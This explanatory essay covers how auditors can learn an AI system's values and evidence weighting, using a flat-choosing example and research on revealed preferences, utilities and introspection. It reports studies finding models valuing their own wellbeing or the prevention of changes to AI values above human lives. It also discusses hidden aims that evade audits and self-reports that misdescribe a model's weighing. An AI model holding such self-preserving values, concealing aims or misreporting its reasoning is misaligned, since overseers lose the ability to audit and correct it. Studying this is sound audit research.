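# Transparency of an AI System's Values and Information Fusion to Human Auditors

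## What would a transparent AI decision show to an auditor?

An AI system is transparent to the extent that people can find out how it reaches its decisions. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, and courts in the United States have used one to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These systems combine many pieces of information into one output, giving some considerations more weight than others. Auditors would like to see that weighting, because they must judge a system on evidence rather than on its developer's word. Some auditors work inside the organisation that built the system and some work outside it, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders tend to doubt internal audits, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

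What there is to see depends on how the system works, and a very small decision is enough to bring out the main distinctions.

### A choice between two flats

Suppose a system must choose between two flats for a tenant who cares about price, light and noise. Its designer has written the rule by hand. Each flat gets a mark out of ten for cheapness, for light and for quiet. The rule multiplies each mark by a weight, adds up the products and picks the flat with the higher total:

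score = 3 × cheapness + 4 × light + 3 × quiet

| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Light | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Quiet | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | | 63 | 61 |

Flat A wins by two points. The weights contain the system's value system, meaning what its decisions favour and how much of one good it trades for another. The term doesn't imply feelings or awareness. If one mark of cheapness corresponds to €50 a month in rent, then one mark of light is worth four thirds of that, or about €67. An auditor who has the three weights can work out all of these exchange rates.

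The 5 for quiet in flat A is the average of the landlord's rating of 9, a former tenant's rating of 3, and a reading on the city's noise map that converts to 3. Combining several inputs or sources into one estimate or decision is called information fusion. A designer who trusts landlords less might count the landlord's rating half as much as each of the others. The estimate then drops to 4.2, flat A scores 60.6, and flat B wins, although the system still puts the same value on quiet. If the designer instead keeps the plain average but swaps the weights on light and quiet, flat A scores 59, flat B scores 65, and flat B wins again.

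Someone who learns only that the system picked flat B can't tell which of these changes was responsible. The difference matters a great deal to an auditor, because distrust of landlords is a judgement about evidence, and anyone with a sound meter can check whether it is justified. Measurement can't settle whether to prefer quiet over light, which is a judgement about what is good for the tenant. The two parts overlap, since the final sum also combines inputs and so belongs to the fusion as well. This does little harm in a hand-written rule, because both parts are visible and the designer can change one without changing the other.

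Rules of this kind are standard in research on choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the decisions of a hundred fictional agents that followed such a rule. The researchers gave each agent five random weights between −100 and +100, and the agent chose whichever of two options had the higher weighted sum. One agent was shopping for a condo, and a negative weight on ceiling height would mean it preferred low ceilings. The attributes were given as facts, with no conflicting reports to reconcile, so the experiment covers the value system but little of the information fusion.

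### The same choice in a large language model

The tenant could also ask a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text piece by piece, to choose between the two flats. The tenant pastes in the landlord's description, the former tenant's review and the noise reading, and asks for a one-letter answer.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. In each layer, a part called attention moves information between tokens by computing how much each token draws from the tokens before it. The last token's list can therefore depend on a complaint about traffic many lines earlier. Another part, the feed-forward block, transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's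 list into probabilities for the next token, including the two that matter here, the probabilities of "A" and "B".

The network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that stay the same for every input once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

A large model has a great many activations and parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the company DeepSeek, describes the larger one as having 61 layers, a list of 7,168 numbers per token, and 128 query heads, each of which computes its own pattern of attention. With one such list per layer, that makes about 437,000 activations for every token, not counting what the network computes inside the layers. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion, or about 3 per cent, are active for any one token, because it uses a design called mixture of experts.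 *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this design replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller networks and a gating function that sends each token to a few of them. Each layer of the larger DeepSeek model has 384 of these networks, plus one that every token shares, so the set of parameters behind a decision changes from one token to the next.

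The 4 in the hand-written rule has a meaning because its author gave it one. The model's 1.6 trillion parameters are also called weights, but training adjusted them all together to improve the output, and no single one of them is the weight on light. Nothing in ordinary training requires one group of parameters to handle the evidence and another to handle the preferences. The parameters that help the model detect irony in a tenant's review could also be shifting its answer towards quiet flats.

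Examining a network's individual units, its neurons, doesn't restore the separation either. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. It explains that one neuron often encodes several unrelated features because the network has a limited number of neurons. Researchers therefore search for circuits, which are groups of features linked by weights that together perform a task. Their results have been promising, but the review concludes that the methods still don't give a full picture. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the underlying problem is that it is unclear how a trained network's weights carry out the algorithm it has learned.

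A language model may still have a value system. Its choices between flats may well trade light against rent at a steady rate, even if no component is labelled as setting that rate. But an auditor can't read the rate directly from the model's file, and can't assume that the mechanism producing it is separate from the one that weighs the landlord's word against the tenant's.

### Transparent to whom, and for what purpose?

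Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, treat transparency as a relation rather than a property that a system simply has or lacks. Something is transparent to a particular audience for a particular purpose when relevant, understandable information about it is available and accessible to that audience and sufficient for that purpose.

Each condition can fail separately. If nobody logged the noise reading for flat A, the information isn't available. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a civil society group asks for the model behind a reoffending score and the owner refuses on grounds of intellectual property, so the information exists but the group has no access to it. A diagram of 128 query heads would be neither understandable nor relevant to a tenant who wants to know why she didn't get the bright flat.

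Verma and colleagues use "transparency" more loosely, to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data and decision-making, and use "explainability" for making that information understandable. The stricter definition suits an audit better, because a developer could publish all 1.6 trillion parameters of a model and leave the auditor knowing hardly anything more about light and noise. That developer would have been open, but transparency concerns what the audience is in a position to know rather than how the developer behaves. Hayes and colleagues point out that an organisation can also become transparent without being open, as when a leak reveals more about a secretive organisation than it meant to disclose.

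European data protection law sets a similar standard. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a mobile operator that refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the firm used them. Explaining to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough, but merely handing over the algorithm would not.

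In the version of the flat rule that discounts the landlord's rating, flat A loses 60.6 to 61. A rent €7 a month lower would have reversed the result. Knowing this may be all the landlord of flat A needs to contest the decision or lower the rent, but he learns almost nothing from it about how the system treats light.

Predicting what the system will do in new cases takes much more information. A housing association that plans to let the system choose thousands of flats needs to know the exchange rates and the fusion rule across the whole range of flats it will consider, including basements with no daylight and listings that no former tenant has reviewed. All of this fits into a few lines for the hand-written rule, but somebody has to estimate it for a language model, and an estimate from ordinary flats may not hold for unusual ones.

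Ruling out a hidden aim is harder still. Suppose the rule also adds two points to any flat from one letting agency, but only when the two totals are within a point of each other. Most decisions would not trigger the bonus, so an auditor could receive true explanations of a hundred lopsided decisions, along with weights that predict nearly every choice, and never come across the agency. To rule out such an aim, the auditor has to show that it would not affect the decision for any input the system might receive.

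Hayes and colleagues argue that an algorithm need not be fully transparent if someone can demonstrate that it will not cause harm where people use it. This seems right for a credit score, where auditors can name the likely harms in advance and count them. It helps less with the letting agency, because the auditor there has no such demonstration.

### One decision or the whole system

Explaining the refusal of flat A requires an account of one decision, while the housing association needs an account of the system. Researchers call these local and global accounts, a distinction *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (2022) takes from Weller. The distinction hardly matters for a simple weighted sum, since the same three weights explain every decision. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, notes that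 people generally regard linear models like this as interpretable because they just multiply each element of the input by a factor.

A variable's influence is harder to show when it depends on another variable. The main effect of a variable is the part of its influence that does not depend on the other variables. An interaction is a joint influence of several variables that is not the sum of their separate influences. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates this with house prices. A model values a small house in a bad location at 150,000. A good location adds 50,000 and a large house adds 100,000, so without an interaction, a large house in a good location would be valued at 300,000. If the model values it at 400,000, the extra 100,000 comes from the combination of size and location.

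A sound local account can be a poor global one, partly because inputs interact. Making the house larger adds 100,000 in the bad location and 200,000 in the good one, so an auditor who has studied only houses in bad locations will have the wrong figure for houses in good ones. Giving each input a separate credit does not solve the problem. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a model of bicycle rentals in which the effect of wind depends on the temperature, and points out that separate credits for wind and temperature would not reveal this dependence.

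Accounts also differ in whether they cover what a system does or how it computes it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, of how the code implements that algorithm, and of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For the flats, the scoring formula would give an auditor the algorithm, but the code could implement it in many ways that produce the same results. The noise map might also have been offline during one run, so that the program filled in a default value of 5. An auditor could not learn this from the formula or from a general understanding of the code.

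Creel argues that an auditor can have one of these without the others, and should ask for the one that serves the task. She also notes that in machine learning, the training procedure is a different algorithm from the one the system learns. Engineers can know every line of a language model's training procedure and still not know how the trained model chooses between flats.

Plunkett and colleagues describe three broad ways to find out why a system chose as it did. Researchers can vary the inputs and watch the outputs, which requires only the ability to query the system (black-box access). If they have white-box access, they can inspect its weights and activations. If the system is a language model, they can also ask it. Varying the inputs shows what the system does, and inspecting its internals can show how. The answer to a direct question is harder to classify, because it might describe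 the actual computation or might be the sort of reason people usually give for preferring a bright flat.

### Three tests for an account

A fluent answer of that last kind is easy to mistake for a good explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, guards against this mistake by separating whether the intended audience can understand an explanation from whether it correctly reflects the process that led to the output. An auditor can ask both questions about any account of a decision, and can also ask whether the information is sufficient for its purpose.

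An account of a decision first has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output. Flat B may turn out to be damp, but the account of why the system picked it can still be accurate, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the decision was good. The account also has to be complete enough for its purpose. "Flat B was quieter" could be true and enough for a curious tenant, yet useless to somebody looking for a secret bonus to a letting agency. Finally, a person has to be able to use the account. A full record of every activation behind the letter "B" would be faithful, and complete as a record of that one run, but nobody could read it.

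These requirements can conflict. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may accurately reflect the system's processing but be of little use to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to follow but not fully characterise the system. They don't treat brevity as a fault in itself, since a neuroscientist also describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to her parents. But her colleague can ask for the details she left out and check them, and it is an open question whether an auditor can do the same with a language model.

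## Can a system's values be inferred from its choices?

An auditor can learn how a system weighs light against rent by giving it many pairs of flats and recording which ones it picks. The system doesn't have to explain its choices, and the auditor needs only black-box access. Researchers study people's preferences in much the same way.

### From choices to weights

The auditor first decides which attributes to study and writes descriptions of flats in which those attributes vary independently. If the bright flats were always the expensive ones too, no number of choices could separate light from rent. The system then chooses within each pair, many times over and with the order swapped, because a language model may lean towards whichever option comes first. Finally, the auditor fits a formula that links the differences between two flats to the probability of choosing one of them. A common choice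 is the logit model:

P(a over b) = sigmoid(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two flats' marks on the first attribute, and w₁ is the weight on that attribute. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The revealed weights are the values of w that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a system gives light a weight of 2 and quiet a weight of 1, and flat A is one mark brighter but one mark noisier than flat B. The weighted sum of the differences is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the system picks flat A about 73% of the time.

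The auditor sees the 73% and has to work backwards to the weights. The natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is about 1, so the weight on light must exceed the weight on quiet by about 1. Weights of 2 and 1 would fit, but so would 10 and 9. A second pair of flats can show which weights are right. If the two flats differ only by one mark of light and the system picks the brighter one 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so the weight on light is about 2 and the weight on quiet is about 1. Real experiments use many pairs and let a computer find the best overall fit, since each observed share is uncertain. After 100 choices that split 73 to 27, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

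The size of a revealed weight depends on both how much the attribute matters and how random the choices are. In language models, a setting called temperature controls the randomness of the output. When a model answers with a single letter, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds between "A" and "B". The system above would then pick flat A only 62% of the time, and the auditor would find weights of 1 and 0.5, although the model is the same. In general, if an attribute has weight w and the noise has scale s, the choices depend only on w/s. Weights of 4 and 2 with twice the noise produce the same choice probabilities as weights of 2 and 1.

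Choices therefore identify only the ratios of the weights, unless something outside the data determines the noise level. Those ratios are enough to calculate exchange rates between attributes. One mark of light is worth two marks of quiet at either temperature, and if rent is among the attributes, dividing by its weight gives the value of both in euros. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Reusens and colleagues, who varied the prices of hotel rooms and used a language model's choices to work out what each feature of a room was worth.

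Revealed weights do not automatically separate the value system from the information fusion. The hand-written rule, for example, multiplied quiet by 3 and estimated quiet as the plain average of three sources. An auditor who varies only the landlord's rating will find that each extra mark adds 1 to the score, but a system that cared less about quiet and trusted landlords more could produce the same result. If the auditor varies all three sources and assumes that the system averages them, the three effects must add up to the weight on quiet. They add up to 3 here, and they still do in the version that discounts the landlord, where the effects are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2. The auditor could not infer this weight from the choices alone, without the assumption about how the system handles evidence.

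### Utilities for whole outcomes

Many of the things an auditor might ask about have no attributes in common. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between states of the world such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Instead of weighting attributes, they gave every outcome a utility of its own, using a model that bears the name of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). Each time the system compares two outcomes, the model treats it as drawing one value from each outcome's bell curve and picking the higher:

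P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. If x's mean is one point above y's and both spreads are 1, the system picks x about 76% of the time. A wide spread for an outcome means the system's choices involving it are erratic.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Each model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options and used an algorithm to select the most informative pairs to ask next. They then checked whether the answers were coherent, meaning that a single ranking could account for them. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The utilities fitted to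 the answers also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

A low rate of cycles shows that a model's choices follow some ranking, but not what the ranking is based on. A system that always picked the more cheerfully worded option would also produce no cycles. Two other tests gave results that are harder to explain this way. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. Larger models also tended to rank intermediate situations by where they were likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

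Among the findings, exchange rates between goods attracted the most concern. Mazeika and colleagues asked about several quantities N of a good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. Quantities of two goods are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. By this method, OpenAI's model GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

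The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small differences. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b values, so a ten-to-one rate requires a difference of only 2.3a. If a model's choices barely respond to the number of lives, a is small, and a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate. A ten-to-one rate could therefore reflect a strong preference between countries, or a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on quantity. An auditor should ask for the slopes along with the rate.

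### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues describe their data as mainly stated preferences, because the models answered questions about hypothetical worlds. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the same utilities appear when a model is doing a job.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that the earlier utilities had remained stable when the questions were translated into seven languages, reworded or combined with unrelated text. None of those changes gave the model a task. They therefore embedded the choices in tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from the question alone. The models could reason briefly before choosing. They tested five models, from a small Llama model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each made 122,500 choices among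 50 outcomes.

The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were largest for animals, human lives and the model's own preservation. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other three contexts.

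A parallel experiment, in which the models compared countries on traits such as beauty or democracy, suggests that the effect of context is more than noise. Changing the context significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of the tests, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the temperature.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47 across contexts. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of five contexts, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. Some of this shift may be noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. The method also produces huge ratios whenever an outcome's utility is close to zero, and it differs from the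 curve-based method behind the ten-to-one figure for lives. Still, the money value of a human life varied by a median factor of 1.89, even when measured against sums large enough that their utility shouldn't be close to zero.

The defenders can also cite the correlation of 0.96, which supports the claim that models consistently rank saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. It doesn't justify quoting a precise exchange rate without the context that produced it. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or just its guess about what the user expects. For a housing association the effect would be the same, since either change could send a tenant to a different flat. The association also can't treat the bare question as a neutral baseline, because the rankings from that question were among the most unusual of the five.

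### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

If a model's utilities were goals in the ordinary sense, it might put more effort into a task when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted Thurstone utilities for outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a given policy. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

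Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. In each of 8,400 pairs of texts, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models, which did not see the promises, judged which text was better.

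Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility did not change this. The models could write better, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. The promised outcome could matter too, since texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached. But the researchers used the same harmful causes for every model, and picked them as ones that training had probably taught models to avoid.

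This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as things a model strives for, at least in these writing tasks. It is weaker evidence about a value system in the sense of what a system's decisions favour, because neither prompt asked the model to decide between the two outcomes. A consultant might consistently rank one charity above another and still write equally good reports for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which measured preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals, while the results for task performance were mixed or null. Measured utilities may therefore predict decisions that resemble the original questions, even if they don't motivate work on other tasks.

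### Asking for prices

An auditor could ask a model for its exchange rates in money instead of inferring them from choices. Ford and colleagues checked whether such answers are consistent. Suppose a model estimates that a tenant would pay at most €1,000 a month for flat A and €1,100 for flat B, and the rents are €900 and €950. Flat A leaves the tenant €100 better off and flat B leaves her €150 better off, so the rent on flat B could rise by €50 before she became indifferent between them. If the auditor asks the model directly how much that rent would have to change to make her indifferent, the answer should be about +€50. An answer of −€30 would imply that she prefers flat A, whereas the earlier estimates imply that she prefers flat B.

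The researchers put 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels to six models, 15 times each. They then gave each item the value that best fit all the answers together, without assuming how the item's features combine. Even the best fit left typical errors of 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Averaging the repeated answers removes random variation, so these errors suggest that answers to different questions consistently disagree. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured different offers.

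These results don't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the models were estimating what a described customer would pay, and their errors may have come from turning the description into a price. People are also inconsistent about prices, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The disagreement is still a problem for the tenant, because a system that acts on her behalf needs a view of what she would pay, and an auditor may get different answers when checking that view with different types of question.

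### Stated values and revealed ones

The word "stated" covers more than one kind of answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked for choices between concrete outcomes, but researchers can also ask a model which of two abstract values matters more, and then see what it does when the two conflict. The second step gives revealed preferences. (Asking a model to put numbers on its own weights is a different method again.)

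*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed values of 24 models, covering 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. The researchers ranked each model's stated values from abstract comparisons and its revealed values from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in every question, its two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let it answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and discarded those answers. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

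The same models can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the experiment permits. The middle result may offer some support for measured values, since firm abstract preferences often did match choices in dilemmas, and more so in more capable models. But when models could answer neutrally, they did so on between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions, depending on the model. Forcing a choice hides this neutrality, particularly when researchers remove randomness from the output, as they did here, because an indifferent model then gives the same answer every time and appears to have a strong preference.

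Discarding the neutral answers loses information too. "Depends" may mean that the weight on privacy changes with the situation, which a single ranking can't record. Reminding the models of their stated rankings did not reliably make their choices more consistent with those rankings, and the choices of Claude models became less consistent.

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) selected eight models whose answers about values were especially stable. When asked for the most important values in responsible AI, the models favoured fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. When they later ranked a list of software requirements by priority, their rankings often did not match the values they had stated.

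Identifying the value behind a choice also takes some interpretation. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit and found that the models tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so order explains little of the result. However, the researchers assumed that each option had one main value behind it and used GPT-4o to name that value. If a model advises someone to leave a small town, the label might be "fulfilment", but the model may have been responding to the job market.

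### Identical choices, opposite values

More data would help with many of these problems, but even unlimited data can't separate a person's values from their skill, mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. This result also applies to AI systems, since the proof uses nothing specific to humans.

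Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless. Preferring simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out such a contrived planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, the contrived explanation is close to the simplest available, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The same is true of the explanation that the agent values exactly what it does and does it perfectly.

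The opposite values can also explain the same behaviour. If a planner p and reward function R produce the observed behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. The two sign reversals cancel. They add only a few instructions to a program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The first describes a reasonably competent agent, and the second describes an agent with the opposite goals that is just as reliably wrong about how to achieve them.

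The logit model contains a small version of this problem. Choices depend on w/s, and the usual method assumes that the noise scale s is positive, so the system picks the option it values more highly at least half the time. If s is −1 and the weights on light and quiet are −2 and −1, the sum for flat A is (−2 + 1)/(−1) = 1. The system still picks flat A 73% of the time, but it now prefers dark, noisy flats and usually picks the flat it values less.

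The result about simplicity assumes a programming language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, and the researchers acknowledge that one could invent languages where it fails. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the contrived ones, because it must specify exactly where and how the agent goes wrong.

An auditor may reasonably reply that nobody believes the system loves dark flats. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they trace that judgement to "normative assumptions" that people bring to the data about what counts as a plausible goal or as approximately rational behaviour. The most common is noisy rationality, which assumes that better options are more likely to be chosen and that errors are random. The logit model makes this assumption, and the Thurstone model makes a similar one. Noisy rationality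 settles the sign of the weights and allows auditors to estimate their ratios, but it gives wrong answers when errors are systematic. If a system consistently misreads ironic reviews, taking "lovely and peaceful, if you're deaf" as praise, the fit will understate its preference for quiet.

Researchers can replace the assumption with a more specific one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that models particular human biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimates them together with the preferences. In the flats example, an auditor could give the system some noise levels as measured facts and others through reviews. If the system takes stated facts at face value, its choices based on the measured levels show how much weight it puts on quiet, and the difference when it relies on reviews shows how it reads them. Taking stated facts at face value is itself an assumption about the planner,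 and evidence from outside the choices, such as the system's training or activations, may make it more or less credible.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The two explanations of the 73% predict the same choices, so a housing association that wants to forecast the system's decisions doesn't need to decide between them. It can fit weights using its own listings and prompt, hold back some pairs to test the predictions, and repeat this with different wording and tasks to see how much the exchange rates change. The explanations predict different choices if the developer makes the system more competent. A system that liked bright, quiet flats would choose them more often, while one that had been trying and failing to choose dark, noisy flats would start choosing those instead.

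Even the forecast covers only the attributes the auditor varied. An experiment that leaves out the letting agency's name can't reveal the secret bonus its flats get in near-ties. One that includes the name may still miss the bonus, because a simple weighted sum has no term for a bonus that depends on the other attributes. To find it, the auditor would need some reason to suspect that the agency matters, and would then have to build many near-ties and vary only the agency in each.

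## Can a system report its own weighing accurately?

The easiest way to learn how a language model weighs light against rent when choosing a flat is to ask it. One question replaces hundreds of paired choices, and the answer might include factors the auditor didn't think to vary. But the model may only repeat the reasons people usually give for liking bright flats. To test whether reported weights are accurate, researchers need decisions where they know the model's actual weights and common sense wouldn't be enough to guess them.

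### Reporting weights learned from examples

Plunkett and colleagues designed their hundred fictional agents for this purpose. Each agent made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The five weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, by continuing their training on 5,000 new examples, 50 choices by each agent. None of the examples stated a weight.

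Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of every agent, and the researchers estimated its revealed weights with a logit model. These correlated with the agents' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well. The researchers asked for the models' own reports in separate conversations, so a model couldn't work out its weights by rereading its choices. They showed each model further pairs of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without letting it state a decision. They asked ten times per agent and averaged the answers.

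In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. A third experiment used a hundred agents that had appeared in no training example, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The weights in those choices were native, meaning they came from the model's existing ideas about what the character would like.

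| Correlation of reported with revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights, reports by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

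The first row shows that the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices, could barely guess the weights from common sense. The fine-tuned models must therefore have drawn on something they had learned. The last row matters most for an audit, because the training on reports also improved accuracy for preferences that nobody had deliberately put into the model.

Plunkett and colleagues compare these figures with the highest correlation observed in people, about 0.80. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report that result in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, for which they asked people to make choices and then report how they had made them. The trained models come close to 0.80, but that figure is not typical of people, whose accuracy varied a good deal. The participants could also remember what they had just chosen.

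A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the revealed weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. Some of the unexplained variation may come from error in the revealed weights, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five numbers. But there can be errors that matter to an auditor even when the correlation is high. If a model overstated every weight by 20, the correlation would still be perfect, but true weights of 40 on light and 20 on quiet would become 60 and 40, and a mark of light would appear to be worth one and a half marks of quiet instead of two. The experiment shows that the reports contain information about the weights, but not that an auditor can calculate exchange rates from them.

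It also didn't test whether a model can report an interaction. The agents followed a weighted sum, the revealed weights came from a linear model, and the model could answer with only five numbers. None of these could represent a bonus that one letting agency's flats receive in near-ties. The native preferences may well have included interactions, but the linear fit would have averaged over them, and a report that matched the average would have counted as accurate.

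### The same choices with and without accurate reports

A follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), found that the ability to report weights is much less dependable than the ability to use them. The study repeated the experiment with five open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose as the agents would, with correlations of about 0.9 between revealed and true weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had clearly negative correlations, so they tended to report their weights the wrong way round. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

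In a longer look at the largest model, good choices developed before good reports. Early in training, the correlation between revealed and true weights was already 0.82, while the correlation between reported and revealed weights was only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been shown a correct report. Google's Gemma-4 models did not show this delay. In the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, good reports either developed alongside good choices or never developed, depending on the training settings.

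An auditor who looked only at how well these models chose would have had little warning that some of their reports were nearly worthless. The prompt can also affect how accurate the reports are. When Atkinson and colleagues let the largest Qwen3 model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though the researchers tried this in only one run.

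The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. The researchers had trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters in each layer, which they could remove a few layers at a time. The removals affected the version with accurate reports five or six layers earlier than the other version. They then retrained the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported poorly, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports improved markedly. One possible explanation is that a preference can reach the report only if it is available before the layers that put things into words, while a preference stored later can still determine the choice of "A" or "B".

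### Does the report depend on the decision?

Even an accurate report may not come from the process it describes. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning might have taught a model to choose low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say that it prefers them, with no connection between the two when it answers. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where training makes a report correct without the state it describes causing it.

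The tenant looking for a flat might not care, as long as the report is correct. An auditor has more reason to care, because the developer may retrain the system. If retraining makes the system give less weight to quiet but doesn't change how it describes itself, its report will stay the same even though it is no longer accurate.

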